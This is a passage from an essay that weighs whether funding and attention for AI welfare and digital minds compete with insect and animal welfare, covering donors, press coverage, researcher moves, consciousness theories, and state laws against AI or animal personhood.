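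Birnbaum thinks digital minds has, or will probably gain, more status and "perceived coolness" than insect welfare, and that this could attract far more people to the field. This is an impression, but he had just attended the field's main conference, and the growth in fellowships supports it. He is unsure how good the newcomers will be, and he does not claim that insect welfare will lose people as a result.

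A participant in the 2024 debate week argued that unless new donors and workers appeared, a 5 percent share for AI welfare would have to come from other causes. All animal welfare work in effective altruism received about $54 million in 2023, so this share would have made AI welfare nearly as large as that whole field, partly at its expense. The participant thought most effective altruists would oppose this if they understood what they were voting for.

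A defender of AI welfare accepted part of this argument, agreeing that the field did not yet have the people or the strategy to absorb $50 million a year and that so much money might do harm. The defender also thought AI welfare could attract donors from outside effective altruism and should try to do so before competing for the movement's existing money. That would protect funding for animals only if the outside donors would not otherwise have given to animals.

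According to The Digital Minds Newsletter, Mark MacCarthy argued in a piece for the Brookings Institution that other problems deserve scarce resources more than the moral status of AI does. His objection applies to any spending on AI welfare and does not imply that the money should go to animal welfare instead. Faunalytics' *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* compares the two causes directly, calling animal suffering "documented and immediate" and AI suffering a futuristic concern. Yet Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, treats both as among the great ethical challenges of the century.

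The animal advocate Tobias Leenaert uses the history of animals to defend early work on AI. He concedes that protecting systems that never feel anything would waste resources. But if AI might become able to suffer, he wants at least some people to consider its moral status before society depends on it too much to think clearly. He makes the same argument about farming animals on other planets, which is easier to oppose now than after it has started. His argument supports a small early field, but it is little help in deciding whether that field should grow faster than insect welfare.

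### What the attention is worth

Much of the attention to AI consciousness does little to help anyone raise money for AI welfare. Will and colleagues reported that in early 2026 the Guardian ran a piece calling AI consciousness a red herring and an editorial calling legal personhood for AI an "ill-advised debate". The historian Yuval Harari asked for a worldwide ban on AI personhood, and a coalition of unions, faith groups and AI researchers made a similar demand. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants developers to remove the illusion of consciousness from their products.

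Some of the coverage was also shallow. In January 2026, thousands of AI agents began posting on Moltbook, a social network for bots, where many appeared to debate their own consciousness and invent religions. MIT Technology Review called it "peak AI theater". Ning Li later suggested in a preprint that humans had driven most of the viral stories. Episodes like this raise counts of press coverage without improving understanding of sentience.

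People who work on digital minds do not necessarily want more publicity. Lucius Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts on the governance of digital minds. Most preferred building institutions quietly to running public campaigns that people could dismiss as hype. Moskovitz also worried about confusing the public. Some animal charities avoid publicity too, so low press coverage of shrimp is partly a choice and a poor measure of what shrimp charities lack.

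### Evidence of crowding out or spillover

No public record shows a donor moving money from invertebrates to AI welfare. The closest case is Good Ventures, which cut funding for both at the same time and later reopened to digital minds but not to invertebrates. Nothing suggests that it used savings from one to fund the other. The Navigation Fund supported both causes.

There are small signs that people interested in AI are directing money towards animals. Frontier Animals reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, best known for its grants on AI risk, has announced an animal welfare round of $2 million to $4 million, though the money may not arrive until next year. That would exceed the $1.3 million a year in known grants for invertebrates, but the round covers animal welfare in general, and it is unclear whether interest in AI welfare influenced it. Frontier Animals adds that work on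 AI's effects on animals is far behind, and that building a community before starting concrete projects has left people confused about its purpose.

The evidence on researchers is mixed. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of Sentience Institute, has spoken publicly about his shift from animal welfare to the moral status of digital minds. The institute's two papers in the June 2026 newsletter were both about AI. If he would otherwise have kept working on animals, his shift reduced the research time devoted to them. Sebo, by contrast, works on both and uses interviews about AI to talk about insects. Two careers are too few to show which pattern is more common.

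Animal organisations have also started to work on AI. Anima International, which campaigns for farmed animals, has launched a newsletter on making AI systems take animal welfare into account, beginning with *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*. People from Anima International and Sentient Futures were among those who successfully recommended that the European Union's code of practice for AI mention risks to non-human welfare. This work takes staff time away from conventional campaigns, but it is still meant to help animals, so it would be misleading to count it as crowding out.

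The two fields may compete more over ideas than over money. The philosopher Ned Block argues that views on which AI systems can be conscious tend to conflict with views on which simple animals can be. A theory that ties consciousness to sophisticated information processing might include a future AI system but not a shrimp, while one that ties it to biology might include a shrimp but would rule out any computer. A donor persuaded by AI research of the first theory could become less willing to fund work on shrimp. Birnbaum sees the opposite effect, because people who care about AI welfare are usually willing to act on low probabilities of consciousness, which also favours helping insects.

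The clearest setback shared by the two causes is legal. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that stop courts and agencies from recognising animals, nature or AI systems as legal persons. Will and colleagues report that Matthew Liebman, who analysed the statutes, sees them as a backlash against attempts to widen moral concern. Fear of AI personhood may not be why legislators included animals, since campaigns for animal and environmental personhood are older. But Missouri's Senate passed a bill against AI personhood in 2026 before the state's House killed it, and Tennessee enacted its own law. If other states copy the Idaho and Utah wording, alarm about chatbots could close a legal route for animals, regardless of how donors divide their money.
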